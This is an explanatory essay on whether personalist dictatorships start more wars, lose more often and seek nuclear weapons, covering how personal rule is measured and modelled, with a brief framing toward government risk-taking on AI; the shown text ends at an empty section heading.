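# Personalist autocracies and risky foreign policy: the evidence on war, nuclear weapons and what it implies for AI

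## Personalist rule and the claims made about it

A personalist autocracy is a dictatorship in which one ruler controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no party or military body can reliably restrain or remove him. For about twenty-five years political scientists have asked whether these governments behave differently abroad from other dictatorships, and many have concluded that they do. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and he ruled Iraq for twelve years after a foreign coalition drove his army out. In Argentina, by contrast, the senior officers of the military junta forced out their president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of the Argentine surrender to Britain in the Falkland Islands in June 1982.

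Both regimes took the risk of starting a war, but they differed in who could punish the ruler for a bad decision. Political scientists call the people who can do this the domestic audience. In a democracy, they are the voters. In Argentina in 1982, they were a few generals and admirals, and in Iraq in 1990 it is hard to name anyone.

### Democracies, autocracies and personal rule

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a government that citizens cannot vote out in competitive elections. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999), a review of two decades of research on how countries become democratic, divided autocracies into the three types that most later work uses. In a party regime, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, a ruling party decides policy and who gets office. In a military regime, such as Argentina between 1976 and 1983, a group of officers does. In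 a personalist regime, such as Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler himself does, and any party or army has little independent power. Some governments mix these features, and the Persian Gulf monarchies fit none of the three types well.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) presents a data set of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine whose interests the leadership group represents and whether that group can constrain the dictator. A regime can therefore outlast its leader. In Iran, for example, the shah and the son who succeeded him belong to one regime. The clerics who overthrew the monarchy in 1979 founded another, which lasted through the change from Ruhollah Khomeini to Ali Khamenei. The data set separates military from personalist regimes because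 officers in a military regime are more able to constrain the leader, even though the two types may have identical institutions on paper.

Personalism is the degree to which power in an autocracy is concentrated in the ruler, and it can change while the regime stays the same. The Communist Party governed the Soviet Union under both Stalin and Khrushchev, but nobody in the party could have removed Stalin in his later years, while Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. In *Making it Personal*, a draft of an article on nuclear weapons, Way and Weeks (2012) list how rulers reach Stalin's position and stay there. They use secret police and several overlapping military and paramilitary forces to spy on and coerce opponents inside and outside the regime, reorganise institutions so that no rival becomes too powerful, and fill the top posts with relatives, cronies or nobodies. These methods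 don't require a primitive state, since Stalin dominated an enormous bureaucracy.

Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the best-known advocate of the view that these differences matter for war, added a distinction between civilian and military rulers, which gives her four types. A machine has a civilian leader whom other civilian elites can remove, and a junta has a military leader whom other officers can remove. A leader whom nobody can remove is a boss if he is a civilian and a strongman if he is an officer. Saddam often wore a uniform but never had a military career, so he counts as a boss. Idi Amin, the army commander who seized Uganda in 1971, would be a strongman. (Journalists use "strongman" more loosely, for any domineering ruler.) Bosses and strongmen make up Weeks's personalist category.

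### Three claims

Jessica Weeks of UW–Madison stated two of the three claims plainly in a short interview, saying that rulers with unchecked power "start more wars, and lose a lot more frequently". The third is about nuclear weapons.

The idea that personalist regimes start more conflicts developed over about a decade. Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry (2002), in *Dictatorial Peace?*, applied Geddes's categories to international conflict after 1945 to test whether dictatorships of the same kind keep the peace with each other as democracies do. They found no clear dictatorial peace, but found that democracies and personalist dictatorships were unusually likely to come into conflict with each other, and supposed that the democracies were starting these conflicts. Reiter and Stam (2003), in *Identifying the Culprit*, examined which side moved first and found that personalist dictatorships were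 more likely to challenge democracies, while democracies were not more likely to challenge them. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, then compared every combination of autocracies, including hybrids. Personalist regimes were more likely both to start disputes and to be the target of them. Being targeted more often is hard to explain by aggressive rulers alone, since a government that others threaten more often may just have worse neighbours.

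*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) gives the fullest statement of the claim. Weeks argued that personalist regimes have no effective domestic audience and tend to bring to power people already inclined to use force. More surprisingly, she also found that civilian regimes with powerful elite audiences, which she calls machines, were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

The claim that personalist rulers are more likely to lose comes mainly from Weeks's book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), whose results Alexander Downes summarised in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016). Machines won their wars and lesser disputes about as often as democracies did, while bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to lose. Unconstrained rulers were also far more likely to stay in office after a defeat. Juntas only partly fit the pattern. They started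 more disputes than machines and democracies, as would be expected of unconstrained regimes, but they did not lose wars significantly more often, and their leaders lost office after a defeat at roughly the same rate as leaders of machines and democracies.

Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. They argued that personalist rulers see the weapons as protection for their own hold on power and face fewer people at home who can object. Pursuit here means an active effort to build a weapon, which goes beyond exploring the option but does not require success. Libya pursued nuclear weapons until 2003 and never got one, whereas North Korea built them.

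### Reading the numbers

Weeks's phrase about starting more wars is imprecise, because the book's result on starting conflicts is about militarized disputes. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another, ranging from a warning with troops at a border to an invasion. Most never become wars, which are usually defined as having at least 1,000 battle deaths.

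Researchers prefer to study disputes because wars are so rare, and the choice can change the result. Peceny and colleagues report that since 1945 no two personalist dictators had gone to war with each other, and neither had any two military regimes, but some pairs of single-party regimes had. Counting only wars would therefore make party regimes look more dangerous than personalist ones. Counting disputes reverses the order, because pairs of personalist regimes had no fewer disputes than mixed pairs, while pairs of party regimes seemed to have fewer. A handful of wars, such as the one between China and Vietnam in 1979, is weak evidence either way.

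Initiation means being the first side in a dispute to threaten or use force. It does not imply blame, since a state that fires first after a long provocation is still the initiator.

To study initiation, researchers arrange their data in directed dyad-years. A dyad is a pair of states, and a directed dyad treats each direction separately, so for 1990 Iraq's possible action toward Kuwait is one row and Kuwait's possible action toward Iraq is another. Without the direction, Peceny and his co-authors could see that democracies and personalist regimes clashed but not which side began it. A world of 150 states has 150 × 149 = 22,350 directed dyads, so fifty years produce more than 1.1 million rows, nearly all of which record no initiation. The number of rows overstates the amount of evidence, because one ruler of Iraq accounts for 149 rows in a single year, and these are hardly independent observations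 of personal rule.

Results usually come as one of two ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that personalist regimes start a dispute in 20 of every 1,000 directed dyad-years and democracies in 10 of every 1,000. The odds are 20/980 for the personalist regimes and 10/990 for the democracies, and dividing the one by the other gives an odds ratio of about 2.02. Many studies get there through logistic regression, a model of the form

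log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that a dispute begins, one of the x's marks whether the regime is personalist, and the others stand for things the researcher wants to hold constant, such as the military balance. A coefficient b corresponds to an odds ratio of e^b, so a coefficient of 0.7 means that the odds roughly double.

An odds ratio of 2 means about twice the probability only when events are rare. If 600 of 1,000 cases in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another had the event, the odds ratio would be 2.25, but the probability would be only one and a half times as high in the first group. Doubling the probability of a rare event also leaves it rare. In the invented example, personalist regimes have no event in 98 per cent of their rows.

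A hazard ratio compares the rates at which something happens in two groups, counting in each period only those to whom it has not happened yet. It suits questions like when a country begins a nuclear weapons programme, because a country that has begun one is no longer at risk of beginning one. If each year 4 per cent of the personalist regimes without a programme start one, and 2 per cent of other regimes without a programme do, the hazard ratio is 2. If those rates held for ten years, about 34 per cent of the personalist regimes would have started a programme, compared with about 18 per cent of the others, so the ratio between those shares would be a little less than 2.

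Both ratios depend on the comparison group. "Twice as likely" may mean twice as likely as democracies, as machines, or as all other kinds of government, and these figures can differ. A statistically significant difference is one that would rarely appear by chance if the groups behaved alike. A real difference can fail this test if there are too few cases to detect it. Weeks reports that machines are no more belligerent than democracies, but the strength of that finding depends on how large a difference her data can rule out.

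### What the older contrast hid

Before this work, most research on domestic politics and war compared democracies with all other states. Immanuel Kant expected representative governments to be more peaceful, while realists in international relations have replied that states conduct foreign policy in much the same way whoever governs them. After the Cold War, research became heavily statistical and centered on the finding that democracies seldom or never fight each other. Scholars commonly measured regimes with an index such as Polity, which scores each country by how democratic its institutions are. Such an index gives little information about who inside a dictatorship can stop the ruler. Geddes and colleagues point out that a coup that replaces one ethnic group's officers with another's may barely change a country's Polity score, even though the people in charge and the interests they serve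 have changed.

The problem was clearest in research on nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks reviewed earlier studies and found near-agreement that regime type hardly mattered. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke had called claims about domestic politics "much exaggerated" in 2007. Matthew Kroenig had found that democracies were, if anything, more prone to seek the bomb. Way had co-written two of the studies that found little or no effect, so he was partly correcting his own work. He and Weeks argued that scholars had grouped personalist rulers with dictators who had weaker motives for a bomb and more people able to block them.

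Suppose that in a given decade 2 per cent of democracies, 2 per cent of party and military regimes, and 4 per cent of personalist regimes begin a nuclear weapons programme. If personalist regimes are a third of all autocracies, the rate for autocracies as a whole is about 2.7 per cent, only a third higher than for democracies. Few states have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a gap of that size would be very hard to distinguish from chance. A study that compared only democracies and autocracies could therefore miss that personalist regimes were twice as likely as the others to start a programme.

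Splitting the category also creates problems, because each group becomes smaller and more groups mean more comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. The exchange over democracies and personalist regimes shows how quickly comparisons multiply. In *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, a reply to Reiter and Stam, Peceny and Beer (2003) reported that single-party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes with personalist dictatorships, while personalist dictatorships were somewhat more likely to start them with single-party regimes. They suggested that relations among kinds of autocracy may matter as much as relations between autocracies and democracies. The pattern could also be a chance result of making many comparisons. A reason given in advance for expecting a particular difference helps to distinguish a real pattern from a chance one, which is why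 the theory of the domestic audience is so important in this field.

If the theory is right, a dictatorship can become less dangerous without becoming a democracy. Dan Reiter drew that lesson for American policy in his introduction to the Reiter and colleagues reviews. He argued that a civilian dictator who has to answer to other members of the elite can be a peaceful member of the international order, and that Russian aggression might ease if the Russian elite found a way to limit the president's power.

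Governments now face a choice about advanced artificial intelligence that looks somewhat similar. They can speed up its development to get ahead of a rival, but this raises the risk of catastrophe. Does the record of personalist rulers on war and nuclear weapons help predict which governments would take that risk?

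## How researchers measure personal rule

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a dictator's colleagues could stop him, so they look for outward signs, such as who appoints the generals, and turn them into a category or a number. They disagree about which signs to count, and some score a whole regime once while others score it every year. That second difference largely explains why Stalin is classified as a party ruler in one data set and a personalist in another.

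### Scoring whole regimes

Barbara Geddes drew up a list of yes-or-no questions for each of her three regime types, which she and her assistants answered from the published work of country specialists. For party regimes, the questions included whether the party existed before its leader took power, whether it had working local branches and whether it controlled access to high office. She assigned each regime to the type with the most yes answers, or to a hybrid type if it scored well on more than one list. Each regime kept the same label for as long as it lasted.

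Geddes, Wright and Frantz kept that rule in their 2014 update and gave monarchies their own category. Each year's labels describe the situation on 1 January, so a regime that seizes power in March first appears the following year.

### Weeks's eight questions

Weeks needed codes that could change during a regime's life, so she went back to the raw answers behind Geddes's typology and built an index of personalism from eight of the questions:

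1. Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favour?
2. Do country specialists regard the politburo, or whatever body corresponds to it, as a rubber stamp?
3. Does the leader personally control the security forces?
4. Did he choose most of the members of the politburo or its equivalent?
5. Is his successor or heir apparent from his own family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group?
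6. Has he seriously undermined the normal military hierarchy, or created new forces loyal to himself?
7. Has the regime killed, imprisoned or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from the wrong region or ethnic group?
8. Has he shut the officer corps out of most decisions?

The index is the share of yes answers, and a line at 0.5 separates personalist rulers from constrained ones.

Take Stalin around 1950. He could promote or destroy any official, the Politburo approved what he had already decided, and he had picked its members. The security police answered to him. He had broken the army's command in the purge of 1937 and 1938, when Marshal Tukhachevsky and many other officers were shot, and after the war he kept the generals well away from politics. That makes seven yes answers. The heir question gets a no, because the men who succeeded him were party colleagues and not relatives. A score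 of 7/8, or 0.875, makes him a boss. (Weeks's own entries may differ on a detail, but he would need at least three more no answers to reach the line.)

The Soviet Union also scores high on Geddes's list of questions about single-party rule. The Communist Party existed before Stalin took power, had branches everywhere, controlled appointments and chose his successors from its own leadership. The answers have to describe the regime from the revolution to its collapse, and the party constrained its leader for most of that time. Geddes therefore classifies the Soviet Union as a single-party regime throughout, while Weeks classifies it first as a boss regime and then as a machine.

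Geddes classifies Mao's China as a single-party regime for the same reasons, and Weeks also codes Mao as a boss, but he is a less clear-cut case than Stalin. After 1969, for example, army officers held many Politburo seats, so a coder could reasonably answer no to the last question.

A separate set of questions about the military's place in government divides civilian from military rulers, which yields the four types. Weeks's data for 1946 to 1999 contain 717 country-years (one country in one year) of machines, 410 of juntas, 691 of bosses and 637 of strongmen. Bosses and strongmen, the two personalist types, account for 1,328 of the 2,455 country-years, or 54 per cent.

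Some non-democracies fit none of the four types, and Weeks left them in a residual category. *Checks and Balances*, an online teaching chapter that reuses her data, compares her categories with a composite democracy score. Her democracies all score above the average and her four types of autocracy cluster well below it, while the residual group is the most spread out. This supports the line she drew between democracy and dictatorship, but it doesn't help us judge whether she separated bosses from machines correctly, because a democracy score contains little information about that difference.

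### Estimating a hidden quantity

Weeks gives each of her questions the same weight. Joseph Wright, a political scientist at Pennsylvania State University, worked with Geddes and Frantz on an index that estimates the weights from the data. Like hers, it has eight components. Both cover control of the security forces, a rubber-stamp party leadership, appointments that depend on loyalty, and purges of officers. The new index omits the question about the heir and adds one about whether the leader created the ruling party. Coders answer the questions for every year from 1946 to 2010, and the score runs from 0 to 1, so a ruler's score can rise during his time in office.

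The method, called an item response model, comes from educational testing. An examiner can't see a pupil's ability, only which questions the pupil got right. If some questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong pupils from weak ones, the pattern of right and wrong answers allows an estimate of the ability behind them. Here the pupil is a dictatorship in a given year and the ability is the ruler's personal power, written θ. The probability of a yes answer is

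p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

where b measures how hard it is to get a yes, and a how sharply the question separates more personal regimes from less personal ones. The computer estimates a, b and θ together. A question whose answers usually agree with the answers to the others gets a large a, and a question whose answers look random gets an a near zero and hardly affects the score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling the security police has a = 2 and b = −2, and that having a private paramilitary force has a = 2 and b = 2. In the average dictatorship, where θ = 0, the chance of a yes is 88 per cent for the police and 12 per cent for the paramilitary force. Now take a ruler who controls the police but has no paramilitary force. The probability of those two answers is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.78, if his θ is 0, and about 0.49 if it is 1 or −1. So 0 is the best guess, but a much stronger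 or much weaker ruler could easily have produced the same answers. The error band is the range of θ values that remain plausible. There are only eight questions, and more would narrow the band.

Two assumptions behind the model are questionable. The model finds whatever the answers have in common, and researchers assume that this is personal power. They also assume that a yes to a given question means the same thing everywhere. This is hard to defend for purges, since some dictators purge their officers because they are too weak to resist, and others because they have become strong enough to be a threat.

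Sumner and Gandhi (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, used the same family of models with a different set of signs. They assume that dictators come to power with the help of elites who could also remove them, and that a ruler who survives this early period is likely to last. Their signs include how many official positions the ruler holds, whether close relatives have political office, cabinet changes, purges, and where the ruling party came from. Most of these are on the public record. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) note in *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper on autocracy and economic growth, that Wright's index puts more emphasis on control over the means of coercion. Sumner and Gandhi's model also smooths the scores within each ruler's time in office, which reduces noise but can blur a sudden seizure of power.

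V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg, has country experts rate many features of government for each year. Of its measures, researchers most often use the presidentialism index as a proxy for personal rule. For this index, the experts rate whether the executive respects the constitution, whether the legislature can investigate it, whether the courts are independent and whether someone other than the executive runs elections. These are all checks by formal institutions, so a communist party's power to dismiss its leader at a closed meeting would not improve the country's rating. As a result, a regime run by a party and one run by a single leader can score much the same. Another V-Dem item records how far a government portrays its leader as having extraordinary personal gifts, which is closer to a measure of propaganda than of power.

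| Measure | Years | What receives a score | Can it change within a regime? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geddes's typology | 1946 to the late 1990s | Regime | No |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's update | 1946–2010 | Regime | No |
| Weeks's index | 1946–1999 | Country-year | Yes |
| Wright's latent index | 1946–2010 | Country-year | Yes |
| Sumner and Gandhi's index | 1946–2008 | Country-year, smoothed within each ruler's tenure | Yes |
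| V-Dem presidentialism | Long before 1945 to the present | Country-year | Yes |

Except for V-Dem, these measures cover only dictatorships and end by 2010, so anyone scoring a current ruler has to extend them or use another measure. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021) built a separate index for democracies from 1991 to 2020 and found that personalism in them had increased. Because the index is separate, its scores aren't directly comparable with those for dictatorships.

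### How well the measures agree

Blattman and colleagues turned six measures of power concentration into yes-or-no indicators and compared them across autocracies. The six were the Geddes, Wright and Frantz categories, Wright's latent index, Sumner and Gandhi's index, V-Dem presidentialism, and two older measures of formal checks on the executive, one from the Polity project and one that counts branches of government with a veto. Weeks's index was not among them. Most correlations were around 0.2. If two indicators each label half of all cases personalist, a correlation of 0.2 means that they agree on 60 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Correlations between measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

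The two measures of formal checks had the highest correlation, at 0.46. The two measures by Geddes, Wright and Frantz had a correlation of 0.43, which is low for the same team working on the same regimes. Sumner and Gandhi's index and Wright's latent index use the same statistical method and are meant to measure nearly the same thing, but their correlation was 0.13.

All six measures classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as a personalist dictatorship and differ only on when it became one and when it stopped. Their classifications differ more for Mao, and for Iran under both the shah and the ayatollahs. Part of the difference over Iran probably arises because the categorical coding puts monarchies in a separate category, so a shah who dominates his government is coded as a monarch whatever his score on an index of personal power.

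The choice of measure can decide the result of a study. Blattman and colleagues tested whether personalist autocracies grow more slowly than other autocracies. With Sumner and Gandhi's index, income per head was about 1 per cent lower in the first year after a change to personalist rule, but with Wright's index the estimated difference was slightly above zero. Studies of conflict and nuclear weapons use the same few measures, so a finding that appears with only one of them is weaker than its statistical significance suggests.

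The measures may capture different things that are all called personal rule, so a low correlation between them does not prove that most are bad. Blattman and colleagues define personal rule as the concentration of power in one person or a small elite, so a clique of five generals might qualify, though Weeks would call it a junta.

### Drawing a line through a scale

Weeks divides rulers at 0.5, so a ruler with three yes answers out of eight falls in a different category from one with five, who falls in the same category as one with all eight. Blattman and colleagues had to draw similar lines, often at the middle of the sample, and they concede that most of the underlying scales have no natural dividing point. They defend the approach by arguing that regimes do come in types and that a comparison between two groups is easy to interpret.

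Joan Timoneda finds that economic performance is markedly worse only at the highest levels of personalism. If risky foreign policy follows the same pattern, an average for a broad personalist category would overstate the risk from moderate regimes and understate the risk from extreme ones. Using a continuous score doesn't fully solve this problem, because the usual model assumes that each step up the scale has the same effect. Researchers would have to estimate the effect separately for low, middle and high scores, and there may be too few wars for that.

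### Reading power from conduct

Researchers who code a past dictatorship know how it ended, and this may be the most serious weakness of these measures. If a ruler launches a disastrous invasion, historians ask why nobody stopped him and conclude that nobody could. A coder who reads their histories then marks his politburo as a rubber stamp. If the same ruler had let his colleagues talk him out of the invasion, the histories might describe a collective leadership, or say nothing on the subject. Iraq's army chief of staff in 1990 later said that he learned of the invasion of Kuwait only after it had begun. That is good evidence that Saddam had shut his officers out of decisions, but a coder who relies on it is using the war to measure personal rule, which is then supposed to explain the war.

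A few mistakes of this kind can create a false finding. Suppose there are 100 unconstrained rulers and 100 constrained ones, and ten in each group start a war, so personal rule makes no difference. Coders classify everyone correctly except three constrained rulers, whom they label personalist because they started wars. The personalist group now has 13 war-starters out of 103 (12.6 per cent), and the constrained group has 7 out of 97 (7.2 per cent). Personalist rulers therefore seem about 75 per cent more likely to start a war, although the coders got 197 of the 200 cases right.

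Some features of the data reduce the risk that coders' knowledge of a war affects their scores. Geddes wrote her questions to explain how dictatorships break down, not why they fight, and most of the answers rest on domestic facts such as who the heir was. Researchers can also use the previous year's score to predict this year's conflict, though this helps less if the coder scored both years with the war in mind. Matters of public record are less open to this bias than judgments are. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, an online index, uses signs such as loyalty oaths, presidencies for life, relatives in government, monuments and portraits on the currency, and it estimates a personality-cult factor separately from an institutional one. However, such signs can miss real power. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his formal offices in 1979 and continued to rule Libya for more than thirty years.

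Removal from office can bias the codes in the opposite direction, by making a ruler look more constrained than he was. Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in 1964, so he is now seen as a leader they could remove. If the plot had failed, he might have been remembered for turning the party leadership back into a rubber stamp. Rulers who lost office after a lost war will tend to look constrained for the same reason, which would make unconstrained rulers seem to survive defeat more often than constrained ones even if they do not.

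## Why a personalist ruler might take more risks

Political scientists have proposed five main mechanisms by which personal rule could lead to wars or weapons programmes. Two come from Weeks's work on war, and she and Christopher Way added two more to explain why personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons. The fifth, that advisers keep bad news to themselves, comes from several scholars. The mechanisms can operate together, but in some the ruler understands the risk and accepts it, while in others he doesn't know how large it is.

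### Nobody to punish failure

Weeks's main argument is that a personalist ruler will fight wars other leaders would avoid, because he can expect to stay in power after a defeat that would end their careers. In a non-personalist civilian regime, which Weeks calls a machine, senior officials can vote out a leader who has dragged them into a bad war, and most of them will keep their posts under his successor. A personalist ruler's officials have no such power over him, and many would lose their posts if he fell.

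In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) trace the difference between regimes to whether the elite belong to an organisation that helps them act together and whether they command troops. Officers in a military regime have both an organisation and troops, while party officials have only an organisation. A personalist ruler's favourites have neither, and they compete with one another for his approval.

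A short formula makes the argument more precise. Let p be the leader's chance of winning, B his gain from victory, c his cost of fighting, q the chance that he loses office after a defeat, and L the value he puts on office. If peace is worth zero to him, he attacks when

pB − c − (1 − p)qL > 0

The last term is the chance of defeat, multiplied by the chance that defeat costs him his office and by what the office is worth. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of winning that he will accept:

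p* = (c + qL) / (B + qL)

Take B = 10, c = 2 and L = 20. For an accountable leader with q = 0.6, the threshold is 14/22, or about 0.64. For a ruler with q = 0.125, it is 4.5/12.5, or 0.36. (The 0.6 is an assumption, while the 0.125 comes from research on what happened to personalist rulers after defeats.)

Now suppose that each of them gets 100 opportunities to attack, with chances of winning spread evenly from 0 to 1. The accountable leader takes the 36 above his threshold. His chance of winning these averages 0.82, so he loses about 18 per cent of his wars, or roughly 7. The other ruler takes 64, with an average chance of 0.68, and loses 32 per cent, or roughly 20. He fights nearly twice as many wars and suffers about three times as many defeats, although both have the same army and ambitions.

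Assuming that opportunities are evenly spread is a simplification. A neighbour that knows a ruler will fight at poor odds may arm itself, which lowers his chances of winning, or may give him what he wants without a war.

Weak accountability could also lead to defeat by making the ruler try less hard. In the formula, each additional percentage point in the chance of winning is worth (B + qL)/100, which is 0.22 to the accountable leader and 0.125 to the unaccountable one. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith 2025) presents a fuller model in which a secure ruler also tries less hard. Its autocrat keeps power by paying a small group of supporters. He gradually replaces the ones he dislikes, and those who remain become more loyal because they expect the payments to continue. As he becomes more secure, he starts more disputes but puts less effort into them, because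 he benefits more from spending the money on his supporters.

A test of the prediction about starting disputes used data on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. New autocratic and democratic leaders had a similarly low chance of entering a dispute. The chance rose with time in office for autocrats and fell slightly for democratic leaders. This supports the link between security in office and risk, but it isn't specific to personal rule, since a politburo or a junta can also be a small group of supporters. Autocrats who lasted twenty years may also have been different, from the start, to those who fell after two.

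The formula assumes that a leader who keeps the peace will stay in office. If an accountable leader has a 30 per cent chance of losing office anyway, and a victory would save him, his threshold drops from 0.64 to (2 + 12 − 6)/22, or 0.36, the same as the unaccountable ruler's. Accountability therefore discourages war less when a leader is already in danger of losing office. Political scientists call going to war in that position gambling for resurrection. It may help explain why Galtieri, whose colleagues could and did remove him, invaded the Falklands three days after mass protests against his government.

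### When losing office means death

The most serious objection to Weeks's argument concerns how much a ruler loses if he is removed. A defeated prime minister can retire, but rebels killed Gaddafi in 2011, and Saddam's successors hanged him in 2006. Even a small chance of removal might make a personalist ruler very cautious if removal means death, perhaps for his family too.

The decision depends on the product qL, which is 0.6 × 20 = 12 for the accountable leader. This fear would make the ruler with q = 0.125 just as careful only if it raised his L to 96, nearly five times the accountable leader's.

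Weeks replies that the low probability of removal outweighs the severity of the punishment. Personalist rulers have stripped power from the people who might overthrow them, and they know that others in their position have survived humiliating defeats. A ruler who could be killed if he lost power is in some danger even in peacetime, so fear should deter him from war only to the extent that defeat makes losing power more likely.

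This is a reasonable reply, but it rests on a judgment about how much rulers fear death, which no data set measures. Fear could also partly explain the low rate of removal. Rulers who thought a defeat would kill them would have avoided war, so the defeated rulers on record would mostly be those who had good reason to feel safe.

### Men who trust violence

Weeks's second mechanism concerns who becomes a personalist ruler. Such rulers usually seize power in a coup or revolution, or inherit a party and then destroy their rivals in it. Cautious people rarely attempt this or rarely succeed. Those who succeed have learned from their own careers that violence works, and many want more than to stay in office. In the formula, such a ruler has a larger B. If B is 20, the threshold falls to 0.44 even when q is 0.6, so he attacks and loses more often, even though his colleagues could punish him.

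Drawing on psychological studies of tyrants, Way and Weeks argue that many personalist dictators are extreme narcissists who treat the state's achievements as their own and see nuclear weapons as a way to be taken seriously. They mention Gaddafi, who gathered more than 200 African kings and tribal rulers in 2008 to promote a single African government, and Kim Jong Il, whose birth, according to the North Korean government, coincided with a double rainbow and a new star. But the people who made these diagnoses never examined the men, and a propaganda story about Kim's birth is poor evidence of what he thought of himself. Decades of flattery could also have produced a dictator's grandiosity, in which case it wouldn't explain how he rose to power.

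A leader's past can matter even when the leader is not a personalist ruler. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reported that former rebels are particularly likely to seek nuclear weapons, and advised governments to worry more about proliferation when one rules a state (Fuhrmann 2015). One proposed reason is that people who have fought for independence put little trust in allies' promises of protection. Some of these leaders answer to voters. Menachem Begin, who had commanded an underground group against British rule in Palestine, faced an election three weeks after he sent the Israeli air force to destroy an Iraqi reactor in June 1981.

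Comparing the founders of personalist regimes with the sons who inherit them is a rough way to separate the effect of the ruler from the effect of the institution. The sons should be more careful than their fathers if a violent rise to power explains most of the risk-taking, but should behave much the same if the absence of a domestic audience explains most of it.

### Advisers who withhold bad news

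An official who depends entirely on the ruler has little reason to tell him that his plan will fail. Frantz and Ezrow argue that the friends and relatives whom personalist rulers appoint tend to be less able than officials who have worked their way up a party or an army, and that these appointees withhold unwelcome news for fear of punishment. As a result, the ruler is more likely to misjudge whether another state means its threats. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Frantz said that such rulers have purged the people who would have warned them and are left with "a bunch of yes men".

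The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin use a formal model to explain why a ruler who wants to survive might choose bad advisers. In the version in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), a ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable to a rival, so he appoints an adviser to find out. The adviser receives a signal that is right with probability θ, which is his competence and lies between 0.5 (a coin toss) and 1. If the adviser reports danger, the ruler takes a costly precaution and survives. If the adviser conceals a warning and the danger is real, the rival wins and rewards him; if the danger isn't real, the ruler stays in power, finds out and punishes the adviser.

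Let v be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, w the wage of a loyal adviser and π the punishment for a disloyal one. An adviser who has received a warning conceals it if the rival's reward is greater than

R* = w + [(1 − v)(1 − θ) / (vθ)] × (w + π)

With invented values of v = 0.25, w = 1 and π = 3, a good adviser (θ = 0.9) who receives a warning can be 75 per cent sure that it is right, and he will betray the ruler for any reward above 2.3. A poor adviser (θ = 0.6) can be only 33 per cent sure, so he will require a reward above 9. The poor adviser is more loyal because he is less able to tell when betrayal would benefit him.

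In the model, a ruler picks a less competent adviser when he has more to lose. Repression raises the stakes, because a ruler who has executed his rivals can expect to be executed himself if he loses power. So the fear of death that might make a personalist ruler cautious also worsens the information he acts on.

The link from this result to disastrous wars is looser than the paper's title suggests. In the model, a frightened ruler picks the poor adviser because this lowers his chance of losing power, but he then takes burdensome precautions more often than he needs to. Egorov and Sonin explain reckless wars by adding that the ruler relies on the same people for decisions where betrayal isn't an issue. On those decisions, the poor adviser in their example is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the good one 10 per cent. They say they are not offering a theory of war. Their list of rulers' blunders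 also includes the Falklands invasion, which a junta ordered rather than a single ruler.

Poor information leads to more wars only if the errors lean toward optimism. If advisers were as likely to understate the chance of victory as to exaggerate it, the ruler would also pass up wars he could have won. Fear makes the errors optimistic, because subordinates shade their reports toward what the ruler wants to hear. Suppose they add 20 percentage points to every estimate. A ruler with a threshold of 0.64 will then attack whenever his true chance is above 0.44. He will take 56 opportunities out of 100 and lose 28 per cent of his wars, which is close to the record of the ruler who has nobody to fear. He would regard himself as cautious, and a researcher who saw only his wars and defeats could not tell whether he was misinformed or had nobody to fear.

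Flattery can also work in favour of peace. If the ruler wants to avoid a war, his advisers will find reasons to avoid it.

### A bomb instead of a better army

Way and Weeks's argument about nuclear weapons begins with the ruler's fear of his own army. He needs capable generals to deter foreign enemies, but they can also overthrow him. Saddam restricted communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan together, coordinate units or hold basic training exercises. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad was unwilling to promote officers from outside his Alawite minority. Such methods protect the ruler from a coup but weaken the army.

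A nuclear programme seems to protect a ruler without strengthening an army that could overthrow him, because scientists build the weapons and they can't stage a coup. A bomb deters invasion. It also makes foreign governments wary of plotting against him, because a rogue officer or a terrorist group might get the weapons if his regime collapsed. Way and Weeks call this regime security, as distinct from national security. They think Saddam's fate can only have strengthened Kim Jong Il's wish for a bomb.

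Nuclear weapons are an imperfect solution. They can't protect the ruler until they are built, and before then the programme may invite an attack, as Iraq's did in 1981. A completed arsenal also needs people to guard and fire it, probably officers. Way and Weeks themselves cite an argument by Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind that nuclear weapons help the Kims keep the support of the North Korean military. If that is right, the programme is partly a way to keep the generals loyal rather than a way to depend on them less.

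A ruler who weakens his army for fear of a coup should lose conventional wars more often. If he knows how weak it is, he should also start fewer of them, though his officers may be afraid to tell him.

### Nobody to refuse the money

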